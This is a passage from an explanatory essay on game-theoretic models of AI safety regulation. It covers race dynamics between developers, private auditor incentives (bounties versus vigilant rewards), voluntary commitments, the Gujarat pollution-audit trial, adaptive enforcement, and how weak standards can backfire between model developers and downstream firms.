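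Firms can overregulate each other in the same way. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, Han and colleagues model safe firms that can slow down unsafe rivals by also slowing themselves. This punishment reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but if it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also reduces unsafe conduct in the low-risk region. Rewards that speed up safe firms don't have this side effect.

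### Harm outside the race

In the results so far, a disaster harms only the firm that causes it. Bova and colleagues also consider harm to people outside the industry. If this harm is about 20 per cent of the benefit to society of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, they find that inspection improves welfare in many more cases and overregulation is no longer an important concern. Firms behave as before because they don't bear the extra harm, but fewer of the risks they take are worth taking for society.

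If a disaster does outside harm equal to h times the prize, society prefers safety when r is above (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). This threshold falls as the harm grows relative to the prize.

| Outside harm from a disaster | Society prefers safety above, if s = 1.5 | Society prefers safety above, if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% |
| One-fifth of the prize | 28% | 63% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% | 38% |
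| Ten times the prize | 3% | 7% |

On this simpler measure, harm of a fifth of the prize makes only a modest difference, so the 20 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as a general rule. But once the harm is several times the prize, hardly any serious risk remains acceptable, and the best detection probability rises. With harm of ten times the prize, it is about 73 per cent if s is 1.5 and 89 per cent if s is 4. Raising detection above those rates again gains nothing, because the remaining unsafe firms are taking risks that are worthwhile even when harm to outsiders is counted.

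Whether a disaster also harms the other firms in the race matters less. Han and colleagues find that in a short race, shared disasters leave the three regions unchanged, because a safe firm that is losing to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. Bova and colleagues model shared disasters differently and find that the dilemma zone is larger but firms are easier to deter.

Their language-model example, which they called purely illustrative, shows how much depends on these estimates. In the 2023 preprint, Bova and colleagues supposed that models such as GPT-3 carried a risk of disaster of around 50 per cent, mainly through misinformation, and that skipping precautions made development about four times as fast. At that speed, society accepts risks of up to 75 per cent, so they concluded that inspection would mostly lead to overregulation. The 2024 version replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4 and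 kept the same numbers.

Bova and colleagues based the speed advantage of four (s = 4) on an unusually demanding precaution, in which companies could not release a language model until it had stopped confidently giving false information. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities might delay it by only a tenth, giving s = 1.1. The dilemma zone would then run from 9 to 70 per cent, with a 50 per cent risk well inside it. Even with s = 4, a 50 per cent risk would be too high if a disaster did as much harm to outsiders as the prize was worth.

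The harms that people worry about have also changed. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 concerned cybersecurity, and the victims of a cyberattack are mostly outsiders. If developers expect to bear little of that harm, their own risk of losing the prize may be small while the risk to everyone else is large. They could then fall well within the model's low-risk region by their own estimate and still need a regulator.

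### Government inspectors and private ones

Since nobody knows the risk in advance, Bova and colleagues ask who should inspect firms. One option is a government agency that always inspects well. The other is a market of private auditors who choose whether to invest in good inspection. The government pays these auditors unless they miss a violation. Both the agency and the auditors catch 60 per cent of unsafe firms when they inspect well.

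The government does better in the dilemma zone because it deters every unsafe firm, while private auditors sometimes grow complacent and let unsafe conduct return. The government does much worse in the low-risk region, where it keeps catching firms that it can't deter and that society would rather leave alone. Private auditors give up there because they would keep missing violations and losing their pay. Bova and colleagues conclude that the market copes better with uncertainty because it can fail where inspection isn't useful.

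This comparison is less favourable to private auditors than it looks, because the government is rigid only by assumption in the model. A real agency could also notice that its inspections weren't deterring anyone, look into how dangerous the violations were, and move its inspectors elsewhere.

Private auditors leave when inspection fails to deter violations, and this can happen even when the risk is high. Suppose that even good auditors catch only 30 per cent of violators, s is 1.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Society wants these firms to be safe, but at that detection rate they choose safety only if the risk is above 65 per cent. The auditors keep missing violations, lose money and stop inspecting properly, although the market needs more inspection. If outsiders bear much of the harm, the same can happen when auditors catch 60 per cent of violators, because the firms still accept risks that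 society does not.

The comparison also depends on which cases are common. Bova and colleagues average welfare by giving equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 100 per cent. About 60 per cent of those cases fall in the low-risk region, 27 per cent in the dilemma zone and 13 per cent in the high-risk region. An agency that inspects everywhere will look worse on that mix than one that inspects only systems that have shown signs of danger.

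The model leaves out false alarms, and including them would probably strengthen the case for private auditors. Where firms are safe anyway, auditors get paid whether or not they inspect well, so they save the expense of inspecting well. A government that kept inspecting those firms would sometimes sanction them by mistake.

As Bova and colleagues acknowledge, both arrangements need a capable government to find out what the private auditors missed. They also find that auditing works less well with ten AI companies than with 50. Behavior becomes more erratic when there are few firms to imitate, and good auditors appear less often in the dilemma zone and more often where risks are low. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, where only a handful of developers compete.

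### Races between well-connected firms

In these models any firm may race any other, but real companies compete in different numbers of markets. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places firms on networks where each races and imitates only its neighbours. The firms still face the same safety costs and risk, and differ only in their connections.

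Putting the firms on a grid with four neighbours each changed very little, but networks in which a few firms have many links and most have few made a large difference. In short races on these networks, unsafe conduct became less common in the dilemma zone, though it didn't disappear. The effect was stronger when a firm's rivals also tended to be rivals of each other.

The best-connected firms, or hubs, explain much of this. In short races they tend to choose safety, and other firms copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some firms permanently safe, starting with those that had the most links. With s = 1.5 and a risk of 50 per cent, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe development among all firms. With a risk of 10 per cent, where society prefers speed, it held back the other firms much less.

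This suggests that a regulator could concentrate its inspections on a few influential developers and rely on other firms to imitate them. But in long races, making only the best-connected of 1,000 firms safe was usually enough to make every firm safe, including where society would have preferred more risk.

The result also depends on why firms copy the hubs. A hub in the simulation adds up its earnings from many races, so it looks successful even if it does no better than others in each race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of links, the benefit of the network almost vanished. A start-up that looked at Google's total profits might copy Google's safety practices, but one that looked at the return on each product might not. Until someone has studied how AI companies choose their safety practices, a regulator shouldn't count on inspections of the largest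 developers to change the smaller ones.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator that doesn't know the risk might let firms reveal what they think of it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can promise each other to be safe before they race. The promise binds them only if both agree. If a firm promises and then cuts corners, its rival or an institution such as a regulator slows it down. A firm that refuses to promise can take risks without penalty.

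The most successful firms in the lower part of the dilemma zone promise to be safe, keep the promise if the rival makes it too, and otherwise cut corners. A firm that refuses to promise therefore can't exploit a cautious rival. It has to choose between a race in which both firms are safe and one in which both are unsafe, and society's preference depends on the same comparison.

With s = 1.5 and a risk of 60 per cent, two firms that promise earn 50 each, and two that don't earn 30 each, so firms promise. With a risk of 20 per cent, the figures are 50 and 60, so firms refuse and take the risk openly. The regulator doesn't need to know which case applies, as long as it detects broken promises and punishes them severely enough. At a risk of 60 per cent, a firm would gain 10 by breaking its promise, so it must expect to lose at least 10 from punishment.

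Han and colleagues find that this avoids the overregulation that occurs when the institution punishes all unsafe conduct. It also makes firms safer in the dilemma zone than punishment alone does, at least when punishment isn't very efficient. If the punishment is too weak, some firms promise safety and then cheat.

The scheme has a serious weakness when outsiders would suffer. Two firms might both refuse to promise because a 20 per cent risk suits them, even if a disaster would do ten times as much harm to others as the prize is worth. Bova and colleagues recommend voluntary agreements in addition to auditing, but say these can't replace government targets in such cases. The scheme also relies on firms being ready to cut corners when a rival refuses to promise, which is alarming if the systems are dangerous. And if inspectors make mistakes, only the firms that promised risk a false alarm,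 so some firms that would have kept a promise may decide not to make one.

Developers' actual pledges have been easier to escape than those in the model, and several companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause development. In the model, a firm can refuse to make a pledge at the start, but it faces a penalty if it withdraws once the race is under way. A pledge does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it whenever a rival pulls ahead. A pledge to pause only if competitors do is closer to the model. It could work if competitors accepted the same condition, if someone could check that they were keeping to it, and if the penalty for breaking it outweighed the lead gained.

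The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex alleged that OpenAI broke the law by departing from its own published safety framework. Holding developers to such frameworks is one way to give pledges legal force, but a developer can then reduce its legal duties by promising less. For systems that could do great harm to outsiders, the regulator would have to set a minimum standard that binds every developer.

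## Paying inspectors when there is little left to catch

A regulator that deters every firm finds no violations. In the example with 80 low-gain and 20 high-gain firms, it should still keep detection slightly above 30 per cent. But a finance ministry may ask why it pays for inspections that find nothing, and inspectors who expect to find nothing may stop looking carefully. Firms that notice will start breaking the rules again. Once most firms comply, it therefore matters a great deal how a government pays its inspectors and whether it can stick to a plan.

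### Deciding case by case

Suppose a firm gains $6 million from a violation and loses $20 million when caught. An inspection costs the regulator $1 million and always finds any violation. Finding one prevents $10 million of harm. The regulator decides afresh each time whether to inspect, and the firm can't see the decision in advance. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

If firms always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting to save money. Firms would then violate the rules, the regulator would start inspecting again, and firms would return to complying. This cycle ends only when neither side can gain by changing. The regulator then inspects 6/20 of firms, or 30 per cent, which leaves each firm indifferent between complying and violating. At the same time, 1/10 of firms, or 10 per cent, violate the rules, which is the rate at which the regulator is indifferent between inspecting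 and not inspecting.

If the fine doubles to $40 million, a 15 per cent chance of inspection is enough to make firms indifferent between complying and violating, and the regulator halves its inspections. Violations stay at 10 per cent, because they depend only on what an inspection costs and how much the regulator gains from catching a violation. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that harsher penalties have no effect on crime in such a game under a wide variety of conditions. Cutting the cost of an inspection to $500,000, however, would reduce violations to 5 per cent.

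This conclusion has limits. A $5 million fine would not deter the firm even if it were certain to be caught, so raising the fine to $20 million would cut violations from 100 to 10 per cent. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from mostly British studies of crime, found that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law. Real agencies also don't recalculate their inspection rates whenever a fine changes. But the game still shows how higher penalties could fail to reduce violations if the regulator responds by inspecting less.

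A regulator that can commit to an inspection rate does much better. In the table, the regulator's loss is what it spends on inspections plus the harm from violations it misses.

| Regulator | Fine | Firms inspected | Firms that violate | Loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides case by case | $20 million | 30% | 10% | $1 million |
| Decides case by case | $40 million | 15% | 10% | $1 million |
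| Commits to a rate | $20 million | just over 30% | none | about $300,000 |
| Commits to a rate | $40 million | just over 15% | none | about $150,000 |

With a $20 million fine, the two regulators inspect almost equally often. The regulator that commits to a plan keeps inspecting even when it knows it will find nothing, so firms never have a reason to test it. Each inspection looks like a waste at the time. A law that requires a minimum number of inspections, or a budget fixed for several years, could hold the regulator to its plan. An annual review that cut unproductive inspections would make it decide case by case, like the other regulator.

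The game also shows that high compliance doesn't prove that enforcement is good. Nine in ten firms comply when the regulator decides case by case, but that regulator loses as much as if it had inspected every firm.

### Paying by the catch

One way to keep inspectors interested is to pay them a bounty for each violation they find. In the inspection game, larger bounties lead to fewer violations. If inspectors bear the $1 million cost of an inspection and earn $10 million per catch, 10 per cent of firms violate. If they earn $20 million, 5 per cent do.

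That reduction in violations depends on firms not knowing the inspection rate. Suppose an inspector sets its rate publicly. If it inspects 31 per cent of firms, they all comply, and it loses $310,000 per firm. If it inspects 29 per cent, they all violate the rules, and it earns $2.61 million per firm in bounties after costs. It will choose 29 per cent, and a larger bounty makes that choice more profitable. A bounty can therefore increase violations when firms know the inspection rate.

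In the auditing model of Bova and colleagues, AI companies see whether their auditor is strong or weak before they decide whether to be safe. A strong auditor has invested in the staff and tools needed to test the most advanced systems. It catches 60 per cent of unsafe firms, while a weak one catches none, but being strong costs 1 more per firm, which auditors can't recover from their clients. The government can't tell the two kinds apart, so a flat payment to both would give auditors no reason to invest.

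The table shows what an auditor earns per firm under a bounty and under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The reward R is 1.2 in both cases.

| What firms do | Bounty: strong auditor | Bounty: weak auditor | Vigilant: strong auditor | Vigilant: weak auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is strong | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

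In the dilemma zone, where society wants safe development but firms would choose unsafe development, firms learn to behave as in the last row. An auditor that invests then deters every firm from unsafe development, finds nothing and loses 1. The auditor does better by staying weak, so firms stay unsafe.

A bounty of 1.2 would not cover a strong auditor's costs, since the auditor would earn only 0.72 even if every firm were unsafe. A bounty of 2 would cover them, but only until firms began to behave safely. Larger bounties may do harm if weak auditors also catch some violators. If they catch half, a bounty of 2 earns 1 for a weak auditor whose clients all violate, while a strong auditor that deters its clients from violating loses 1. Raising the bounty to 4 increases the weak auditor's earnings to 2, but the strong auditor still loses 1.

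Bounties also encourage false alarms. When every firm complies, the only violations auditors can report are false ones, and Bova and colleagues warn that auditors may fake or exaggerate them. They add that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it credits auditors mainly for finding violations.

Many software companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws, and these "bug bounties" find flaws at low cost. The companies have little reason to avoid this scrutiny, because they offer the money themselves and usually face nothing worse than having to repair the flaw. Bova and colleagues think AI companies would have more reason to avoid scrutiny if a regulator punished them on the basis of the reports.

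### Paying unless the auditor misses something

Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays the auditor R for each firm and takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed a violation. An auditor whose clients are safe only under a strong auditor now does better by investing, since it earns 0.2 instead of 0. The general condition is

R > (cost gap) / (1 − w²),

where w is the share of violators that a weak auditor catches. The square seems to reflect firms racing in pairs, with the auditor keeping its pay only if it catches both. With a cost gap of 1, R must be above 1 if weak auditors catch nobody, and above 1.33 if they catch half of violators. Auditors that are already fairly good can often keep their pay without investing, so the government has to offer them more.

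With R at 1.2, auditors won't invest if they already catch more than about 41 per cent of violators. This may not matter much. When skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, and caught firms must slow to half the safe speed, firms choose safety at risks above 49 per cent if detection is 50 per cent. Raising detection to 60 per cent lowers that threshold to 35 per cent, so the extra investment changes conduct only for risks between 35 and 49 per cent.

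Vigilant incentives weaken the problem of success but don't remove it. While auditors are strong, a firm that is always safe earns the same as one that is safe only under a strong auditor, so firms can drift between the two behaviours. Once firms are always safe, a weak auditor earns 1.2 and a strong one only 0.2, so auditors stop investing. Eventually some firms discover that they can get away with being unsafe. In the simulations of Bova and colleagues, this is one reason some auditors in the dilemma zone are weak at any given time.

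An auditor could also protect its pay by reporting every doubtful case as a violation, because the government takes money back only for misses. The model has no false alarms, so it doesn't show how serious this would be. A real scheme would have to penalise unfounded findings too.

### How large the reward should be

If weak auditors catch nobody, average welfare in the model jumps when R passes 1, because below that point no auditor gains by investing. Raising R further increases the number of strong auditors in the dilemma zone, because auditors are quicker to copy a competitor that is doing much better than they are. The advantage of being strong there is R − 1, so it grows from 0.2 when R is 1.2 to 1 when R is 2.

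But average welfare eventually falls as R rises. When firms are unsafe whatever the auditor does, a strong auditor earns 0.36R − 1 and a weak one earns nothing, so strong auditing pays only if R is above about 2.8. Below that, auditors don't pursue firms they can't deter. Above it, they keep catching and slowing those firms, even where the risk is low enough that society would be better off leaving them alone.

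The government therefore has to choose between two kinds of mistake. With a low R, auditors withdraw where they can't deter anyone, but more firms in the dilemma zone are unsafe. With a high R, auditors remain capable and the dilemma zone is safer, but they also penalise firms for taking acceptable risks. The change is gradual in the simulations because auditors imitate one another imperfectly and don't all switch when R reaches 2.8. If strong auditors caught 75 per cent of violators instead of 60, this threshold would be about 1.8, which leaves less room between a reward that is too small and one that is too large.

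A government is unlikely to know exactly how much more a good audit costs than a poor one. It should therefore set R somewhat above its best estimate of this gap, because it gets almost nothing for its money if R is slightly too low but loses only a little if R is slightly too high.

Bova and colleagues think larger rewards are justified when a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders. An R of 1.2 would lead auditors to stop checking for risks that suit the firms but not the rest of society, so setting the reward too low is the more serious mistake for systems that could cause such a disaster.

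Auditors also have to be willing to take part. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that few businesses would want to depend on a payment that the government can take back after one missed violation. The cost gap could be small if AI companies would pay extra for a respected auditor whose approval impressed customers, or larger than it looks if they would pay extra for a lenient auditor.

### Auditors in Gujarat

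Companies did pay for leniency in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

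The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

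Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings wrongly showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but standard audits cited only 7 per cent for doing so. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives made the difference, not skill or character.

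Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the regulator mostly reserved serious penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in over 70 per cent when a plant was more than ten times over. Honest audits made every violator more likely to be caught, but they raised the expected penalty enough to matter only where the regulator was prepared to impose a serious one.

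The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all the parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, using uncertain estimates of the damage from pollution. In 2015 the state regulator required that auditors be assigned at random, and its software now chooses the auditor.

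The accuracy bonus resembles a vigilant incentive, since auditors earned as much for passing a clean plant as for failing a dirty one. However, Gujarat's auditors had many violations to catch, so the trial doesn't show how the bonus would work where nearly everyone complies. It may still work there, because a repeat measurement checks the auditor's accuracy even at a clean plant. A regulator of AI developers could likewise have a second team repeat some of an auditor's tests and compare the scores, whether or not the model had passed. This would be harder for questions of judgement, such as whether a developer takes its own safety procedures seriously.

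A regulator could also give inspectors something to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly alters the thing an inspector is supposed to monitor and checks whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could ask a developer to plant a known flaw in a test version of a model and see whether the auditor found it. Auditors would then have a reason to stay alert even if no developer had broken a rule for years.

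### Inspecting in order to learn

A regulator may also keep inspecting to learn whether the danger has returned. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) return to the subject of *Predictive Enforcement* in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, this time to study dangers that come and go. Firms sometimes get a chance to gain by breaking the rules, perhaps because someone has discovered a new loophole, but only in high-risk periods. The regulator can't see which kind of period it is. A catch proves that the risk is high, and a series of clean inspections suggests that it is low, but the risk can change at any time.

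One regulator in the model ignores its past findings and acts on the average risk, which reduces its problem to the inspection game. Suppose the risk is high half the time, and during those periods firms get chances to violate at a rate of four a year. Each undetected violation costs $1 million, and inspecting continuously for a year costs $1.5 million. Firms take 75 per cent of their chances, and the regulator loses $1.5 million a year. If a 30 per cent chance of inspection is enough to deter firms, a regulator that could commit to that rate in advance would lose only about $450,000 a year.

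Another regulator uses its findings to estimate the current risk, and inspects only if an inspection is worth its immediate cost. It loses just as much as the one that ignores its findings. Its findings would save it money if they lowered its estimate enough to make inspection wasteful. But it learns only by inspecting, and it cuts back as soon as inspections are barely worth their cost, so its estimate never falls that low.

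A regulator that also values information inspects somewhat more than this, because catching a violation would show that the danger had returned. Firms expect the extra inspections and violate less often, although in this example they still violate at more than half of their opportunities. Che and colleagues describe the wish to learn as a substitute for a formal commitment. Higher penalties also reduce violations when the regulator values information. They don't under the other two regulators, which respond to a higher penalty by inspecting less, as in Tsebelis's game.

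How an agency judges its inspectors can undo this. Che and colleagues cite New York City's inspections for illegally divided housing, where data analysis raised the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate from 13 per cent to more than 70. That is a better use of inspectors' time, but judging them by this figure would discourage them from visiting buildings that looked safe, so they would be slow to notice if those buildings became dangerous.

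The benefit disappears if firms see the same inspection data as the regulator. They then know when the regulator thinks the risk is low, and adjust their conduct until it gains nothing from looking further. In the model, each chance to violate goes to a different firm out of a very large number, so the data could plausibly be kept private. But a handful of AI developers would each know their own inspection history and could probably learn much about the others'. A regulator could delay publishing its routine findings, but this would make it harder for outsiders to see whether it was doing its job.

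It also helps if regulators receive information without inspecting. Che and colleagues show that whistleblowers and complaints from victims can make data useful even to a regulator that inspects only when an inspection is immediately worthwhile, because the regulator keeps learning after it stops inspecting. Mandatory incident reports could do the same for AI.

### Reporters as inspectors

Journalists and other commentators can watch both developers and regulators, but they need a reason to investigate too. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model commentators who advise people on whether to use an AI system. A commentator can pay to investigate, or guess. Correct advice improves its reputation and wrong advice damages it. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and the gain and the damage are each worth 1. If every user follows the commentator's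 advice, investigating raises its expected payoff by 1 before subtracting the cost of the investigation. If that cost is 0.5, investigating is worthwhile as long as more than half of users follow the advice.

Under this incentive, a commentator gains as much by correctly clearing a safe developer as by exposing an unsafe one, so the incentive would last through a long period of good conduct. In practice, news that a company had passed its safety tests would probably attract fewer readers than a scandal, and commentators paid by their audience might behave more like bounty hunters. Balabanova and colleagues find that factual reporting collapses when reputations are worth little.

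If commentators reliably report on developers, developers in the model become safe even without an effective regulator, because users avoid unsafe products. If commentators report on regulators instead, users adopt AI only when they hear that the regulator is doing its job. The regulator benefits from adoption, for example through sales taxes, so it has a reason to stay effective even when it catches nobody. Good conduct by everyone is then stable if effective regulation costs the regulator less than it gains from adoption, safety costs developers less than the penalty for being unsafe, and investigating is worthwhile for commentators. In one simulation, where regulation cost the regulator 5 and adoption was worth 4 to it, regulation broke down.

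Both arrangements rely on users giving up a product after a bad report. That might work for a chatbot that gives its users dangerous medical advice. It would do less to prevent a model from helping with cyberattacks, because most of the victims are not its users, and the report might attract people who want that help.

### Who checks the inspectors

The condition for vigilant rewards assumes that the government eventually learns of every violation an auditor misses. If it learns of only a fraction d of them, and weak auditors catch nobody, R must be greater than 1/d times the cost gap. That is twice the gap if the government learns of half the misses, and ten times the gap if it learns of one in ten. A missed test may never lead to a visible accident, so a government that waited for accidents might learn of very few misses.

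Random rechecks are more dependable. If the government rechecked 20 per cent of audits and always found what the auditor had missed, R would have to be five times the cost gap. The government could pay much less if an auditor that was caught lost the fees from all its clients. A weak auditor with ten violating clients would have an 89 per cent chance of being caught, and an R of just over 1.1 times the gap would be enough to make it invest. But an honest mistake could then ruin a good auditor, and fewer auditors might apply for the work.

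The people who recheck audits also need to be independent. The engineering colleges in Gujarat never audited plants of the kind they were checking, so none of those plants were clients they had to please. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

AI auditing may be especially easy for companies to capture. The people best able to test an advanced model often come from the companies that build them, and may hope to return. Bova and colleagues also worry that AI companies could buy up successful auditors. They compare complacent auditors to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. Assigning auditors at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because with so few developers and qualified auditors, the same pairs would soon meet again.

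When a company bribes an inspector, it matters which of them the law punishes more heavily. In a version of the inspection game with bribery, Spengler (2012) finds that a higher penalty on the briber reduces the number of bribes offered, but officials reciprocate so much more often that corruption rises. A higher penalty on the official leads to more offers but less corruption, because officials reciprocate much less often.

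## When partial enforcement makes things worse

Enforcement that stops short of the deterrence threshold often does little harm beyond wasting money, as in the earlier example where raising detection from 10 to 25 per cent changed no firm's conduct. But a moderate amount of enforcement can be worse than either a little or a lot when firms do something other than comply or ignore the threat. A firm that gets caught might change its conduct just enough that the regulator has to detect it again, or a firm might do less for safety because the law makes another firm do more.

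### Firms that redesign a violation

In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the conduct. The redesigned conduct is still a violation, but the regulator has to detect it again. Because the sanction has an upper limit, the game has three equilibria: the firm complies fully, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

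In a simplified version, the outcome depends on how long the regulator takes, on average, to catch a violation. Suppose a firm gains $2 million a month from a violation, loses $10 million each time it gets caught, and pays $6 million for each redesign. If the regulator takes less than five months, the firm would gain less than the $10 million sanction, so it never starts. If the regulator takes between five and eight months, the original violation is profitable but a redesign isn't, because the firm would gain less than the $16 million it would lose to the redesign and the sanction. It therefore stops when caught. If the regulator takes more than eight months, every redesign is profitable and the firm never stops.

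Now suppose that there are ten such firms, that each does $3 million of harm a month, and that halving the time to detection doubles the cost of detection. In the table, society's loss is the harm minus the firms' gains, plus what the firms spend on redesigns and what the regulator spends on detection.

| Average time to catch a violation | Detection cost per year | Cases per year | Redesign cost per year | Society's loss per year |
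|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | $0 | 0 | $0 | $120 million |
| 16 months | $15 million | 7.5 | $45 million | $180 million |
| 10 months | $24 million | 12 | $72 million | $216 million |
| Just under 8 months | $30 million | none after the first ten | $0 | $30 million, after a single loss of about $80 million |
| Just under 5 months | $48 million | 0 | $0 | $48 million |

A regulator that takes ten months does worse than one that does nothing, because the firms do just as much harm and also spend $72 million a year on redesigns that benefit nobody. Jin and colleagues find that below the spending threshold, more intense monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, because the regulator keeps detecting new versions of the same violation. In the example, the caseload rises from 7.5 to 12 a year, which might be mistaken for progress.

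The usual spending rule, which compares the next dollar with the harm it prevents, leads to the wrong decision here. At 16 months, spending slightly more prevents no additional harm, so a regulator following the rule would cut back. The regulator should instead compare the whole cost of crossing the threshold with the whole benefit. Spending another $15 million a year would cut society's loss by $150 million a year once the firms had stopped.

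The threshold can also move. Jin and colleagues show that if the firm uses AI to make redesigns cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to deter them. If a redesign cost $2 million instead of $6 million, the regulator in the example would have to catch violations within six months, which would cost $40 million a year. If it kept its budget at $30 million, the firms would start redesigning again. A larger sanction lowers the threshold. Doubling the sanction for a redesigned violation would make redesigns unprofitable as long as the regulator caught violations in under 13 months, provided the law allowed a sanction that large.

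*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, an article that applies the same framework to competition law, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as harmful. An agency may see what a firm is doing and still need time to learn that it is a new form of an old violation. The article concludes that frustration with case-by-case enforcement shouldn't automatically lead to broad rules imposed in advance. That conclusion is harder to accept for very dangerous AI systems. A regulator can tolerate harm while it learns to recognise a violation if the harm costs $3 million a month, but not if a single incident could be a catastrophe. For those systems, it needs either full compliance or a check of the developer's precautions before release.

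Some evidence from outside AI suggests that people adapt in this way. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomized trial of audits on vendors selling illegal fish in Chile, using mystery shoppers to track the vendors daily. Audits worked less well when they were frequent or followed a predictable schedule, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. The trial supports the idea that firms can learn from inspections how to avoid them. It doesn't show that frequent audits were worse than none, and fish vendors can change their habits more easily than an AI developer can rebuild a system.

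### Automated screening and scarce reviewers

When a regulator uses AI to look for violations in the hope of crossing the threshold, someone usually has to review what the software flags. Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, the screening's false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it detects violations.

Suppose software screens 10,000 records a month, of which 20 show real violations. It flags 90 per cent of the violations and 2 per cent of the other records. The staff can review 100 flags a month. They choose these at random and always judge them correctly.

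| Screening software | Violations flagged | False alarms | Violations confirmed by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 200 | 8.3 |
| Flags every violation | 20 | 200 | 9.1 |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 18 | 100 | 15.3 |
| More sensitive, with twice the false-alarm rate | 19 | 399 | 4.5 |

Perfect detection adds less than one confirmed violation a month, while halving the false-alarm rate adds seven. The more sensitive software finds one more violation but raises so many false alarms that the staff confirm about half as many violations. If they could review every flag, it would be the better choice, with 19 confirmed violations instead of 18. Doubling the number of reviewers would add slightly more confirmed violations than halving the false-alarm rate, so the regulator should compare what each would cost.

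False alarms harm compliant firms. Here they also delay the recognition of real violations, even if reviewers clear every innocent firm before it suffers any penalty. If the delay pushes the time to recognition above the threshold, firms go back to redesigning, which creates more cases to review and lengthens the queue further.

### A weak standard on the wrong firm

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a downstream company adapts it for a particular use, such as writing up a doctor's notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, ask what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

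The developer first brings the model up to some level of safety and performance, and the downstream firm can then add to both. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the final product, but each pays for its own work. In the basic example, they split the revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, and adding x units costs x². Performance follows the same formula and doesn't affect the choice of safety.

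Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. That happens at 2x = 0.5, so each company contributes x = 0.25 and the product's safety level is 0.5.

Suppose the law now requires the downstream firm to bring its product up to 0.4, a level the existing product already meets. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the downstream firm will have to supply the full 0.4 itself. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend, so it gains 0.0125 overall. The product's safety falls by a fifth, even though it complies with the law and the downstream firm does more work than before.

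If the standard is below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing this, so nothing changes. If the standard is above 0.5, the product becomes safer than it was without regulation, even though the developer still contributes nothing. Only standards between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, by up to a quarter. A regulator could easily choose one of these by accident, because it might not know how safe products already are, or might set one minimum for several industries, some of which already exceed it.

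The table gives both companies' payoffs, including what they earn from performance.

| Legal minimum | Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.7 for the product | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
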